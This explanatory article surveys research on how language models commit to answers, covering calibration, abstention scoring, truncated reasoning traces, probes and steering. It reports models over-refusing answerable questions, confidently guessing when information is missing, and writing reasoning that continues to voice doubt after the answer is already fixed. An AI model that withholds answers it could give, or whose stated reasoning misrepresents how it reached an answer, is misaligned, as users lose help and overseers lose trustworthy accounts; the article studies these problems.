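# What determines how far a language model reasons before committing to an answer

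## What it means for a language model to commit to an answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how likely every possible next token is, given the text so far, and picks one. People often ask these models questions that are hard or leave out information. The model can then settle on one answer at once, reason at length first, or reply in a way that keeps the question open. Five factors affect which of these happens: the model's size, the training that shapes its behaviour, the examples in its fine-tuning data, the computation it spends on the question, and the instructions that come before the conversation.

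Suppose a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks a model how much to give without mentioning what the dog weighs. The example comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues' *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models hold back when they should. A model could reply in at least four ways:

- with a guess: "Give her 100 mg."
- with a hedged guess: "Probably around 100 mg, if she is a medium-sized dog."
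- with a clarifying question: "How much does she weigh?"
- with an abstention: "I can't work out a dose without her weight."

The guess is right for a 20 kg dog, but for a 4 kg terrier it is five times the prescribed dose, and the reply includes no warning about this.

A model commits, in the sense that matters to the owner, when it presents one answer as settled, as the plain guess does. The other replies leave the question open. A hedge is wording that marks an answer as uncertain, such as "probably" or "I am not sure". An abstention is any reply that gives no definite answer, so the question about the dog's weight counts as one. The hedged guess is a borderline case, since it names a single dose and an owner in a hurry may skip over the "probably". Policy refusals, such as declining to explain how to make a poison, are a separate matter. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) excludes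 them from its count because they would make it harder to measure how a model handles what it does not know.

### Reasoning length, timing and expressed doubt

Many current models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before the reply that the user reads. This gives "commitment" a second meaning: the point in the trace after which the model's answer no longer changes. An observer can therefore measure how long the trace is, when the answer becomes fixed, and how much doubt the reply expresses. These tend to go together in people, since someone who thinks for a long time is usually unsure and sounds it, but it is a mistake to infer one from another in a language model.

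Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the traces of three open models after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. The answer usually settled at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, and on average that sentence was nearer the middle of the trace than the end. One model, gemma-4-26B, often settled after only 13–23% of its reasoning tokens. After the boundary, the traces continued with plenty of hedging and rechecking, but the probability of the final answer hardly changed. A model may therefore have settled on its answer early even if its trace is long and full of doubt. These figures exclude questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so they don't cover the most extreme cases of early commitment. High agreement with the final answer before the reasoning has been done is called premature confidence.

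A model that can give an answer has not necessarily committed to it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) separately scores whether a model gives the correct result when interrupted at some point in an arithmetic problem and whether it keeps giving that result at every later interruption. A model that is right a third of the way through but wrong at the halfway mark had the answer available but had not committed to it.

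The confidence expressed in a model's reply can differ from how settled its answer was during reasoning. A model can reconsider its answer repeatedly in the trace and then reply "100 mg" without qualification, or add "probably" to an answer that was stable from the first sentence.

### How developers make a model, and how people run it

Developers start with a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Its size is its parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this stage already creates a pressure to guess. To predict text well, the model must produce a plausible birthday wherever one belongs, even when the training text gives no way to predict the right one. In their simplified mathematical setting,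 if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the base model should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives.

Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers choose example replies and the model learns to imitate them. Preference training then pushes the model towards replies that people rate higher. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which of two replies people will prefer, and then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. A simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from the pairs of replies without a separate reward model. Correctness-reward training, also known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses problems whose answers can be checked.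 The model reasons and answers, a checker marks the final answer right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Nearly all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning uses such a right-or-wrong reward, according to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), and this reward does not penalise guessing.

A model's parameters are fixed once training ends, but whoever runs the model can still adjust how much it reasons and what instructions it receives. Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer, and users adjust it mostly by changing the length of the reasoning trace. A reasoning budget caps that length from outside, while an effort setting, which developers build in through training, makes the model itself reason more or less. The system prompt contains instructions that the deployer places before the conversation. A veterinary app might include the line "always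 ask for the animal's weight before giving a dose", which would resolve the dog example without changing any parameters.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should be correct. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together and is separate from accuracy. A model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes several sources of confidence. Researchers can read it from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, ask the model for a number, or infer it from behaviour such as hedging. These measures can differ within one model, so a claim that a model is calibrated means little unless we know which one the researchers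 used.

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and six in each bin are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30 in the 90% bin and zero in the 60% bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

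A low calibration error is desirable, but a model can achieve it without being able to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. In the same example, if the model had assigned 60% confidence to all twenty answers, its error would have been zero, but the user would have had no way to tell from those scores which answers to trust. The error also depends on the choice of bins, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out.

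### Abstaining often and abstaining well

Two further measures describe how well a model distinguishes questions it should answer from questions it should not. Each requires a test set with both kinds of question.

- Abstention recall is the share of the unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.
- Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions.

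A model that declines everything has perfect recall. If 10 questions in 100 are unanswerable, its precision is 10%.

*MARO* (2026) compares systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, using 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable questions. One system refused all ten unanswerable questions (100% recall), but it also refused 18 or 19 of the answerable ones in each run, so only about 35% of its refusals were warranted. Another system had the opposite problem and never cleanly refused. When a question was unanswerable, it mostly admitted the gap and then offered related information anyway. The percentages are rough because there were only ten unanswerable questions, but both problems are clear, and a single abstention rate would have hidden them.

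A model that abstains more can also withhold good answers. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026), adding an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt led 13 models to decline 272 answerable questions that they had previously answered. In about three-quarters of those cases, the earlier answer had scored at least 0.5 out of 1 for its match with the reference answer. On average, the withheld answers had been nearly as good as the ones the models still gave, so the example made the models decline more often without making them detectably better at choosing which questions to decline.

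For this reason, *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy on answerable questions and abstention on unanswerable ones separately. Recall figures from different papers may not be comparable. For example, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses a stricter definition of recall that also counts wrong answers to answerable questions against the model.

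Abstaining or hedging also does not guarantee good calibration. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 14 models 3,000 questions, including some about invented entities and some about events after the models' training data ended. How often a model abstained or hedged did not reliably correlate with how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy when it did answer. With only 14 models, they could have missed a moderate correlation.

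### When an answer is worth giving

Whether a model ought to answer depends on what a mistake costs. Give one point for a right answer, take away c points for a wrong one, and give nothing for abstaining. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c.

Abstaining earns zero, so answering pays only when p(1 + c) is greater than c, that is, when

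p > c/(1 + c).

When a wrong answer carries no penalty (c = 0), the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than not answering. The threshold rises to 50% when c = 1, 75% when c = 3 and 90% when c = 9. At c = 3, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. For a drug dose, the sensible penalty is presumably higher than 9.

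The idea of a reject option goes back at least to C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition in 1970. Most leaderboards for language models set c at zero, counting correct answers and treating "I don't know" as a failure. Kalai and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule into the question so that a model can adjust to the stakes. They tried this with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. All four abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero. Ignorance alone cannot explain this, because a model that knows nothing can still score zero by declining every question.

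To follow the rule, a model must be willing to abstain, have a usable estimate of p, and compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so poor estimates of p can't fully explain the result. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did better, so the result may not apply to the best current systems.

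### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

The threshold depends only on p, which can be low for two reasons. The question may have one correct answer that the model does not know or has not yet worked out. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty. Or the question may be underspecified, meaning that it lacks a fact needed to answer it or has several reasonable readings. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense class this as aleatoric uncertainty, which a better-informed model would still face.

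More reasoning can sometimes make up for missing knowledge. A model that cannot produce the product of two large numbers at once can multiply them step by step, and it may be able to work out a half-remembered date from other things it knows. Reasoning cannot supply a birthday that was never in the training data or the weight of a user's dog. The model should search for the birthday, and it should notice early that it doesn't know the dog's weight and ask the owner.

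Models do not always withhold an answer when a problem lacks necessary information. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one necessary number from school mathematics problems. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 wrote an average of 1,226 tokens for the intact problems and 3,246 for the altered ones. The extra reasoning could not recover the missing number, yet R1 pointed out the gap and withheld an answer in only 16.5% of cases. GPT-4o, which writes no separate reasoning trace, did so in 46.9% of cases, using about 200 tokens. OpenAI's o1, which does reason, did so in 55.7%, so reasoning does not necessarily make models less likely to withhold an answer. All of these models are now old.

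The two causes can also mix. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film, and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 film. A model that has learned about both films has a reason to ask which one the user means, but a model that has learned only about the later film may answer with great confidence because it can't recognise the ambiguity. The paper therefore distinguishes the ambiguity of the question itself from the part of it that a given model can recognise and answer. In its tests, larger and more capable models could supply more of the valid answers, though even the strongest fell well short of the full set.

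*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that models can often tell that a question is ambiguous when asked to judge it, but still rarely ask the user what was meant.

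## When the answer becomes fixed during reasoning

A reader of a reasoning trace cannot see when the model's answer stopped changing. To find out, researchers cut a finished trace short at many points and make the model answer from what is left each time. This shows the answer the model would have given at each stage.

### The truncation method

Scalena and colleagues cut after every sentence. For each question, they:

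1. let the model reason and answer as usual, and keep both the trace and the answer;
2. split the trace into sentences;
3. give the model the question again with no trace, then with the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on to the end;
4. close the reasoning each time and add "Therefore, the final answer is", which makes the model answer at once;
5. check whether this forced answer matches the original one, and record the model's confidence in it.

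Each forced answer is compared with the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a ten-sentence trace ends in the answer 70, and the forced answers are 21, 21, 56, and then 70 every time. The answer became fixed at the fourth sentence, and the model wrote six more. If the model gave 21 and 56 with confidence, they count as mid-guesses, which are answers it held for a while and then dropped.

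The commitment boundary is the sentence that produces the largest single rise in confidence. Every trace has one, even if confidence climbs evenly, so the evidence that models commit suddenly is the size of that rise. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style math problems, the same model's confidence was mostly close to either its level with no reasoning or its level after all of the reasoning.

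### Where the boundary falls

The other benchmarks were AIME 2025 (harder mathematics), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options). Gpt-oss-20b's answer became fixed after 43–68% of its reasoning tokens, compared with 13–23% for gemma-4-26B. Scalena and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3-14B, conclude that the model family affects when the answer becomes fixed more than the task does. They ran gpt-oss at medium effort, and the answer might become fixed at a different point under another setting.

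These percentages leave out questions the model could answer without reasoning, so the typical boundary in everyday use could be earlier. The researchers also dropped traces in which reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5, so presumably few of the remaining traces ended in a wrong answer.

Gemma's AIME result is also unreliable. The method measures confidence from the first token of an answer, so it can't distinguish two answers that share that token, as 49 and 420 can. This problem affected 57% of Gemma's 90 AIME traces.

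The reasoning before the boundary seems to matter. Some gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH-500 went straight from no clear answer to the final one, but many passed through mid-guesses. Traces with at least one mid-guess averaged 688 tokens, against 306 for the others. When the model attempted the same problem again, it mostly produced the same mid-guesses, so they look more like real candidate answers than noise from the forcing.

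The researchers also corrupted the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces, shifting a random selection of them by up to 5. The model still gave its original answer 61% of the time when 20% of the numbers up to the boundary were changed, compared with 95% when 20% of those after it were changed. With 50% changed, the rates were 27% and 72%.

The comparison is not entirely clean, because in the first condition the researchers also deleted everything after the boundary, leaving the model no later text from which to recover. The tail can also still affect the outcome, since the 72% means that badly corrupting it changed more than a quarter of the answers.

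A separate problem with corruption tests in general is that they can detect where the answer is written, which need not be where the model worked it out. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-3B worked solutions to school mathematics problems that ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the test had mostly detected the written answer. The boundary sentence in a reasoning trace may often be where the result first appears, and changing a number there can change the answer itself. This could explain some of the gap between 61% and 95%.

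### Doubtful wording after the boundary

Scalena and colleagues also found that words such as "wait", "but" and "check" opened a similar share of sentences before and after the boundary. No word's share changed consistently across all three models. A reader therefore cannot tell from a phrase like "Wait, let me check that" whether the answer is still open.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations (the internal values it computes as it processes text), to predict which multiple-choice option the model would finally pick. In 215 of 522 traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, the probe's confidence in one option started at 90% or higher and never fell below 90%. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in these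 traces and 4.5% in the rest. The researchers take this difference as a sign that such steps reflect real uncertainty.

Both findings can be true, because one compares different traces and the other compares parts of the same trace. A hard question may lead the model to write "wait" more often throughout a trace, including after the answer has settled. Boppana and colleagues also tested whether changes of direction in the text came within ten steps of a shift in the probe. The result varied with the model, benchmark and window size. Frequent second thoughts are therefore some evidence that a question is hard, but poor evidence of when the model settled on an answer.

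In two of their examples, the answer became fixed at different points. When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe gave R1's final option over 90% confidence before R1 had written any reasoning. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the probe first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the trace mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to a new answer.

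### Choices that precede the reasoning

If a probe can predict a model's answer from its activations before the first word of reasoning, the model may have chosen the answer before it began to reason. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this on tool calls, which are requests to an outside program such as a weather service. They trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first reasoning token. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so guessing would score 0.5. The score was above 0.90 for both models on each of two benchmarks. It fell at about 5% of the way through the reasoning and recovered by the end. The probe's early prediction matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

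High scores alone don't prove that the model has already chosen whether to call a tool. The prompt lists the available tools, so a careful reader could also predict that no call will follow when none of them fits the request. The researchers therefore tried to change the choice through a technique called steering. As the model ran, they added or subtracted the average difference between activations that preceded a tool call and activations that didn't. They report that this flipped 7–79% of choices, depending on the model and benchmark. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

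When steering changed the model's choice, the reasoning often adapted to the new one. Asked to "play baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally replied that it could not play music, but under steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two AI judges classified the traces in which steering had added a tool call. In the traces where the judges agreed, the model had nearly always invented a supporting fact or dismissed an obvious obstacle.

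The steering results are good evidence that the signal affects the choice, but weaker evidence that the choice is complete before the reasoning starts. The steering stayed on while the model wrote its trace, so it could also have acted through the reasoning. Steering Qwen3-4B to add tool calls on one benchmark worked in 62% of cases with reasoning on and 29% with it off. If the choice had been settled beforehand, reasoning should not have made it so much easier to change.

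Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, gives a plainer example. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 attempts under various system prompts, Qwen3-8B recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and reasoning at length barely helped. Jo then used a second model to interpret Qwen3-8B's activations from just before the recommendation. The interpretation was "walk" in 15 of 22 attempts (68%), compared with 17% of readings on unrelated text. Those 15 attempts included five of the six in which Qwen3-8B went on to recommend driving, which suggests that it defaulted to walking and that reasoning occasionally overturned the default. The experiment covered one question and one small model, and Jo presents the activation results as preliminary.

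### Measuring commitment without a probe

A probe has to learn what to look for, and a forced answer interrupts the model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid both by working directly from the model's own probabilities. For a yes-or-no question they compute, at every token before the answer appears,

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where P(yes) is the probability that the model would continue with a phrase meaning "yes". If δ = 2, "yes" has about 88% of the probability shared between the two answers. The commitment time is the first token at which the eventual answer leads by at least 2 and after which it never loses the lead. The number of tokens from there to the visible answer is the lead time.

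This avoids a problem with always picking the most probable token. A model that does so will write the same continuation if restarted partway through its own text. It will reach the same answer from every starting point, so the restarts can't show when it committed to that answer.

Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write a few lines of working before a verdict. When the question was whether the sum of four numbers is even, the verdict came after 41–54 tokens on average, and the model committed to it 17–20 tokens earlier. When the question was whether one sum is larger than another, the verdict came after about 37 tokens and the model committed 31 tokens earlier, almost at the start, possibly because it is often easy to guess which sum is larger without adding the numbers, whereas evenness has to be worked out. Accuracy on the comparison task was 84%, and in eight of the wrong responses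 the model committed to the wrong answer an average of about 19 tokens before giving it.

The lead was shorter but still positive in a stricter replication. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the text after the commitment time is useless. Steering the model moved δ slightly but did not reliably change the final answer.

### Evidence that the reasoning comes first

Garcia also stopped models partway through their own solutions, and in this test they reached their answers late. Qwen 2.5-3B and 7B each worked through 200 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and Garcia asked for the answer after each step. The table shows the share of problems answered correctly at each stopping point.

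| Model | No steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 24% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 16% | 49% |

The correct answer was available after the first step in 3.5% of the problems the smaller model eventually got right and 4.1% of those the larger model got right, or about four problems each. Garcia concludes that these models compute the answer as they write.

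Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, support this with models that write longer traces. They cut the traces of five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models at every tenth of their length. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no trace to 49–73% with the full trace. To check that the content caused the gain, they replaced each trace with other text of equal length. Across their two benchmarks, the real traces added 18–33 percentage points. Random tokens raised or lowered accuracy by at most about 4 points, and a trace from another question raised it by at most 3 points and lowered it by as much as 18. The real traces with their words scrambled added 0.3–11 points.

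The probability of the final answer climbs gradually in these results, but this is compatible with a boundary at a single sentence because Ballon and colleagues report averages. If ten traces each jump from no confidence to full confidence at a different tenth of their length, their average rises in a straight line, and the jumps only show up in the individual traces.

### Difficulty, model family or method

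The studies disagree partly because they count different things as early. A model can hardly reach the answer to a four-step arithmetic problem after one step, so Garcia's figure rules out only a very early commitment. By the third step, the 3B model's accuracy was already about half of its final level. This is roughly compatible with gpt-oss-20b settling on an answer around the middle of its traces, although steps in a short solution are hard to compare with tokens in a long trace. Another difference is that Garcia tested ordinary instruction-tuned models, while Scalena and colleagues tested models that can keep rechecking long after they have an answer. This extra text lengthens the trace, so the same point of commitment looks earlier as a percentage of it.

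When the answer becomes fixed also depends on the question's difficulty. Boppana and colleagues compared their probe with a second model that read only the text of the trace and judged whether it pointed to an answer yet. On the easier MMLU-Redux questions, the probe was accurate from the start, while the second model took much longer to reach similar accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, both began near chance and improved together. For R1, the mismatch between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where zero means that both improve at the same pace.

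Scalena and colleagues found that model family mattered more than question difficulty, but the way they selected questions explains at least some of this. They dropped questions that a model could answer without reasoning, which removed the easy cases where Boppana and colleagues saw the earliest commitment. Boppana and colleagues' results also show signs of a family effect, since gpt-oss-120b's mismatch on GPQA-Diamond was 0.227, far above R1's.

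The results fit together best if whether the answer comes before or after the written reasoning depends on whether the model can produce an answer without writing anything down. It can do this for a fact it remembers, for many tool calls, and for the car wash question, where the obvious answer is wrong. It usually can't for arithmetic with several steps, so it reasons first. On this view, how difficult a task is depends on the model, and the model family mainly affects how much the model writes once it has an answer. No study has yet varied the task, the model and the method together, so this interpretation relies on comparing separate experiments.

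### Early errors and lasting doubt

Wrong answers also differ in whether the model settles early or not at all. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, distinguish two kinds of failure. In a committed failure, the model starts on a wrong line of reasoning early and stays with it. In a persistent-uncertainty failure, it never settles on an answer, and signs of uncertainty build up until the end.

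They detect these from token probabilities, without forcing any answers. For each trace they measure how uncertain the model was about its next token over the first 128 tokens, the first 256, and so on up to 2,048, and over the whole trace. A simple classifier then uses the uncertainty in each stretch to predict whether the final answer will be wrong. If an early stretch predicts failure better than the whole trace, they label the failures committed. If the whole trace predicts best, they label them persistent.

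They applied this to 23 combinations of model and benchmark, a few of them split by difficulty, and labelled 14 committed and 9 persistent. The label depends on both the model and the benchmark. Gpt-oss-20b was committed on MATH-500 but persistent on GSM8K, where Qwen3.5-2B and Llama 3.1-8B were committed.

The distinction is useful, but the evidence for it is weaker than the counts suggest. Combinations were labeled committed because the early stretch did better, so its advantage in all 14 of them, which the paper emphasizes, follows from the definition. The average advantage was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only a few combinations showed a clear advantage individually. The labels also describe a model's failures on a benchmark as a group, so they can't be used to tell which kind of failure an individual wrong answer was.

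Self-consistency, the common technique of sampling several answers and taking the majority, can mislead if a model makes the same mistake every time, because its answers then agree but are wrong. Thoria and colleagues tested three models on GPQA-Diamond with 15 attempts per question. Agreement among the answers still predicted failure much better than the uncertainty in a single trace, with scores of about 0.78 and 0.42, and this was also true for the model they had labelled "committed". Combining the two signals helped slightly in each case, but the gains could be due to chance. Repeated sampling therefore still seems worthwhile even where early errors are common.

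*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes one case of lock-in, in which a model answered a logic question wrongly with full confidence, both without reasoning and with a little reasoning. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a small distilled version of R1 often made its decisive error early in a competition problem and then built on it with steps that each looked sensible. Such cases are one reason researchers study premature confidence as a possible sign of flawed reasoning. However, the distilled model could sometimes still reach the right answer from the point where it had gone wrong.

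### Forced answers and the model's own decision

A forced answer shows that the text so far is enough for the model to produce that answer, but the model might have abandoned it if it had kept reasoning. Ballon and colleagues found evidence of this when they gave stronger models partial traces that had led weaker models to wrong answers on GPQA-Diamond. Starting from the first fifth of a trace, the stronger models were right in 21–34% of cases when they had to answer at once, and in 43–68% when they could continue reasoning.

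Checking every later cut, as Scalena and colleagues do, reduces this problem because it at least shows that the answer is stable along that trace. Their early-stopping experiment gives some idea of how much of the problem remains. They trained a probe to recognise the boundary and ended the reasoning as soon as it fired. On MATH-500, this saved 39% of the reasoning tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for the probe to fire five times in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. Some of the loss comes from the probe firing too soon, so the loss doesn't measure exactly what the rest of the trace contributes.

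The wording and format of the interruption can also affect the answer. In Ballon and colleagues' test, Qwen3-8B was less accurate after the full trace than after 90% of it. About a quarter of its traces contained a formatting command for the final answer, which pushed the forced choice towards option A regardless of the question.

Forcing an answer also prevents the model from declining to give one. This does little harm in the truncation studies, because their questions have definite answers. In the prednisone example, however, a model that was about to ask for the dog's weight would have to complete "Therefore, the final answer is", and the researchers would record a dose as its answer.

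## How internal doubt turns into a hedge or a clarifying question

For a model to hedge, abstain or ask a clarifying question at the right times, its activations must reflect that the question is doubtful, and that signal must then change the reply. Either step can fail. A model may answer a question about an invented person because its activations don't distinguish the name from a real one, or because they do but the signal doesn't change the reply. The reply looks the same in both cases, but only the first calls for better detection. Most experiments on these steps count abstentions and clarifying questions, which are easier to score than hedges.

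### Confidence and the choice to abstain

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured models' confidence before letting them abstain. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 short factual questions, each with four options, and it had to pick one. Its confidence was the probability it gave to the option it picked. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers first used a separate set of 1,000 questions to rescale them to match how often the model was right.

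The researchers then asked GPT-4o the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. It abstained 56.6% of the time, and more often when its earlier confidence had been low. A drop of 10 percentage points in confidence raised the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. The difficulty of the question, its wording and the availability of relevant text each had roughly a tenth of the effect of confidence.

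At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. Under the scoring rule introduced earlier, answering pays only when p > c/(1 + c), so a threshold of 77% corresponds to a penalty of

c = 0.77/(1 − 0.77) ≈ 3.3.

GPT-4o therefore abstained roughly as if the penalty for a wrong answer were 3.3 times the reward for a right one. This ratio depends on the prompt as well as the model. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did, and advice to play safe. A neutral prompt would presumably have given a lower threshold.

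The threshold was also far from strict. GPT-4o was right on 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. With a penalty of 3.3 points per wrong answer, it would have lost about a third of a point per answer on average. About 60% of the answers it withheld would have been correct, assuming it had also got right in the first round the questions it got right in the second.

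On the questions used for rescaling, GPT-4o's confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time. Answering only the questions with the highest confidence should have raised accuracy by much more than five points, so GPT-4o seems to have used only part of the information it had when choosing which questions to answer.

Some abstentions may reflect little doubt. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option made every tested model abstain far more often. Without that option, the models answered most of the same questions correctly.

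To test whether confidence causes a model to answer or abstain, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B by changing its activations. They derived the steering direction from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

This shows that the direction affects abstention, but it may represent more than confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions by the gap between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstain option. Steering along the direction could therefore directly change the model's tendency to abstain. They estimate that about two-thirds of the effect came through changes in confidence, but the estimate also counts a change in the abstain option's probability as a change in confidence.

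In the last round, the researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold. It abstained more as the threshold rose, unlike the small models that Moon tested, but it was much too cautious. At a threshold of 46%, it abstained half the time even when it was 80% confident.

The other models differed widely in how much doubt they needed before abstaining. In the second round, where models were free to abstain, abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82% across the four models in the analysis. The researchers excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of questions. The finding that confidence guides abstention therefore applies to models that were willing to abstain under that prompt.

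### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

*Knowing but Not Showing* tests whether models recognise ambiguous questions and how they respond to them. Su and Cardie sampled 1,000 questions from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous and, in a separate test, replied to it. GPT-5-nano then labelled each reply as an answer, a refusal, a clarifying question or a combination of these.

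| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions answered | Clarifying question asked when ambiguous | Clarifying question asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 99.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 99.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 92.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 97.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
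| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 98.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 98.8% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 92.7% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 96.5% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 96.3% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 85.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Eight of the ten models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, and seven answered more than 95% of them. None of the models asked clarifying questions often. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most, but it asked slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones.

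The models recognized ambiguity less well than the first column suggests, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as ambiguous ones, so its verdicts were nearly useless. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a gap of about 24 percentage points between the two rates. GPT-4.1 clearly failed at the second step, since it had some ability to tell the questions apart but almost never asked about either kind. Several of the other models had already mostly failed at the first step.

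The test probably also understates how often models keep a question open, because the prompt asked for an answer and a reply that named all three actresses would have counted as a plain answer. GPT-5-nano's labels are also inconsistent. They show GPT-4.1 answering 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, asking a clarifying question about 0.3% and refusing none, but only 91.7% of its replies are labelled as answers with no question or refusal. Under the label definitions, that last figure should have been above 99%, so small differences between models aren't reliable. All ten models are also now old.

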